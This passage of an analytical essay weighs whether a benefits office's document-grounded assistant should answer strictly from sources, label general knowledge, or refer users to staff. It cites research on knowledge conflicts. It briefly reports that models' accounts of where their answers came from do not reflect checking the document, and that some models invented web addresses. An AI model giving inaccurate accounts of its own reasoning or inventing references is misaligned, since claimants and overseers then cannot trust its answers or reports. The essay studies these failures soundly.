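The break-even shares don't depend on *B* or *C*, since the model answers either way. In the invented example, superseded pages spoil the answers to 70 of the 700 covered questions (10%). At that rate, the warning would help or break even on every set except NaturalQA. But differences of a few points may be chance, and language models wrote most of the wrong documents. The prompt without the warning was looser than source restriction, because it didn't forbid the model to use its own knowledge.

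Weaker models lose more accuracy when they are allowed to depart from their sources. Huang and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B to reason about which source to trust. On FreshQA, its accuracy with wrong documents rose from 2.7% to 29.3%, but its accuracy with correct ones fell from 91.3% to 70.0%. The training would improve overall accuracy only if more than about 44% of the documents were wrong. Without documents, this model answered 32.7% of those questions correctly, and even a strong model would score lower than that on questions about the office's local rules.

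A system could also try to detect the disagreement before the model answers. Ye, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing through the Conflict*, compute three scores: how closely the document's subject matches the question's, whether the two are factually consistent, and how well the model could answer from memory. A small trained component passes the scores to the model along with the prompt. On the researchers' own test, the method detected conflicts with an F1 score of 84.3, compared with 71.2 for ordinary prompting. Models switched to the document's answer about 42% of the time when the memory score was below 0.3, and 4% of the time when it was above 0.7.

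The evidence that this method improves answers is mixed. On one question set, documents filled 69.2% of the gaps in Llama 3 8B's knowledge, up from 42.4%. But the results on misleading documents are contradictory. The abstract reports that the method cut harmful overrides by 29.3 points, while the results table, which marks lower figures as better, gives 61.9 for the method and 19.5 for ordinary prompting. Until Ye and colleagues explain the difference, readers can't rely on the method to stop a model from following a misleading document.

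They call the method transparent, but it gives the scores to the model and the developer, not to the user. The office could instead send claimants and staff the warnings suggested earlier when the consistency score is low and the memory score is high. A false alarm would lead to a phone call, whereas a wrong correction could cost a claimant money.

### Labelling what the documents support

An assistant can also give both kinds of information and label each. Asked about certified copies, it might reply, "Our guidance asks for a certified copy of your birth certificate but doesn't explain the term. In general, and not from our guidance, it means a photocopy that a solicitor or similar professional has signed." Under the looser rule, a label like this lowers *C* because a reader who knows a statement is unofficial can check it before acting.

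The model could write the label itself. *Context or Knowledge* (Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues, 2026) studied how models report where an answer came from. Four open models answered simple questions, such as what the capital of France is, with a one-sentence document in the prompt. The researchers then altered intermediate results that the model had stored while processing the earlier text, and asked it whether the answer came from the document or from its own knowledge.

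Removing or replacing the stored document never changed the report. The report did change every time the stored results for the question and answer were replaced with those from a run that had the same question and answer but a different document. The models' reports therefore depended on a trace left by answering, not on going back to check the document.

A model's report of how it reached its answer is the wrong kind of information for a label, which needs to show whether the guidance supports the answer. When a model had answered "Paris" from memory, and Afendulev and colleagues then inserted a document that gave Paris as the capital, the model still reported using its own knowledge. Such reports could help staff check citation faithfulness, but the study does not establish how accurate the reports are in general, because the researchers kept only the runs in which the first report was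 the expected one.

A separate checker is better suited to labelling which sentences come from the sources and which from general knowledge. In *From Storage to Access* (2026), GPT-4o classified facts that a model had added to a set of retrieved ones. It attributed a fact to the retrieved set if it could be derived from that set, and to the model's own knowledge otherwise. It attributed over 80% to the model's own knowledge. A labelling system could sort the sentences of an answer in the same way. Checkers make many mistakes, as the FACTS Grounding judges showed, but a mistaken label often does less damage than a mistaken deletion. If the checker wrongly marks a supported sentence as general knowledge, the claimant can still read it. Marking an invented statement as supported is the dangerous error, because the statement then appears under the office's name.

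Labels also work only if people act on them. In *Usable Is Not Enough* (2026), 22 of 63 people who had briefly used a tool for reviewing research said they would accept its summaries and reports without checking them further. If the same share of claimants ignored the label and it fully protected everyone else, the average harm of an error would fall to about 35% of *C*, and the limit for answering everything would rise from 2.33 to about 6.7. This estimate is generous, since few labels protect everyone who reads them.

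Labelling some of the text can also change how people read the rest. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025), a study of labels on AI-generated images, found that people were more likely to believe false claims with unlabelled AI images when other images had labels. The comparison with written answers is loose, but if the benefits office's assistant marks its explanation of certified copies as unofficial, the unmarked £84 may look as if someone has verified it. *Label Over Logic?* (2026) gives a weaker hint of the same kind. People were less confident when judging comments with faulty reasoning than sound ones, but the difference was significant only when the comments had no label naming their source. The test for whether labels changed this difference was not significant.

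No published trial seems to have compared strict, labelled and free answers from the same model with the same documents. Canedo's experiments come closest but have no labelled condition. In them, models that could use their own knowledge scored 0.068 lower with irrelevant facts in the prompt than with no facts, which is one measure of the risk of free answers. Two of the six models showed no loss. A useful trial would keep the answer format the same across conditions, unlike Canedo's comparison of strict and permissive prompts, and record what readers did next, such as following a link, phoning the office or acting on a wrong answer.

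### Referral to a person

As noted in the earlier calculation, a refusal can be worth more than zero if it sends the user to someone who can answer. If a referral is worth *R* after accounting for the delay and the cost of staff time, the threshold becomes (*C* + *R*)/(*B* + *C*). When *C* is three times *B* and *R* is half of *B*, the threshold rises from 75% to 87.5%. The table applies these values to the invented example as it stood before any pages went out of date. Each figure is a policy's total value, with one right answer counted as 1.

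| Rule | Refusals end there | Refusals go to staff |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | 560 | 710 |
| Strict, plus the 150 surest | 650 | 725 |
| Answer everything | 500 | 500 |

Sending refusals to staff helps the strict assistant more than letting it answer the 150 surest questions, and nearly removes the advantage of the looser rule. This depends on the office having enough staff, because the strict assistant refers 300 people and the looser one refers 150. If people in a queue of 300 had to wait for weeks, *R* would fall and the looser rule would again be clearly better.

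The value of a referral also varies between questions. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) allows for this by stating Chow's rule with a separate cost of rejection for each case. A claimant with a month to request a review can wait for a reply, so the assistant should be cautious. A reply next week is worth nothing to someone who faces eviction in the morning, so the threshold for telling them about free advice at court is lower. These are calculations rather than findings, as no trials appear to have tested referral against a looser rule.

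### Costs that the calculation leaves out

The calculation treats *B* and *C* as if both fell to the same person. In practice, the claimant gets most of the benefit of a right answer, and the operator shares the cost of a wrong one. After *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, an operator has good reason to expect to be held responsible for what its assistant tells people. If an answer repeats an error from a source page, the operator can at least show where the error came from, but it can't do that for an answer from the model's memory. Its *C*/*B* may therefore be much higher than the claimant's, and it may choose a stricter rule than its users would.

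Errors from memory are also harder to fix than errors on a page, but the calculation counts both as one error each.

Estimating *p* is also difficult. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) argues that a model's reported confidence better predicts whether it will stand by an answer than whether the answer is right. Measuring accuracy directly helps, but it requires checking many answers. If staff marked the 150 surest answers and found 135 right, the true rate could plausibly be from 84% to 94%, so the limit on *C*/*B* could be as low as 5 or as high as 15.

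### Where the strict rule is still right

A model's own knowledge is least reliable on facts that few people write about. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, show mathematically that the first stage of training inevitably produces errors on facts that lack repeated support in the training text. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* gives a rough lower bound for arbitrary facts such as birthdays: the error rate is at least about as high as the share of those facts that appear exactly once in the training text. This bound applies to a well-calibrated model that has had only the first stage of training. Einstein's birthday appears many times, and models seldom get it wrong, but an ordinary person's may appear only in an obituary. A system can avoid these errors by declining to answer, as source restriction makes it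 do.

The office's opening hours and review deadlines are facts of this kind, and the strict rule came out ahead for them in the earlier calculation. The case for the strict rule is even stronger for a claimant's own payment record, which should not be in the training text.

Exact identifiers also need a source, even when the subject is well known. *FrontierFinance* (2026), a test of AI agents on financial research, found that 26.7% of the web pages Claude Fable 5 tried to open were on sites it had recalled from memory rather than found through a search. The recalled addresses failed significantly more often than those from searches, partly because models had invented some of them and partly because some sites block automated visitors. A phone number or form reference with one wrong digit is also useless, and a claimant can't tell that it's wrong by looking at it.

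The office can apply different rules to different questions. Suppose that 60 of the 300 uncovered questions in the example are about the office's own arrangements, and that the model would get all of them wrong. It must then be right on 210 of the other 240, or 87.5%. Refusing the local questions and answering the general ones would add 210 right answers and 30 wrong ones compared with the strict rule, which is worthwhile if *C*/*B* is below 7. Giving only the 150 surest answers is worthwhile up to a higher ratio, but adds only 135 right ones. Sorting questions by subject also doesn't depend on how well the model's confidence matches its accuracy, and staff can write the list of local subjects.
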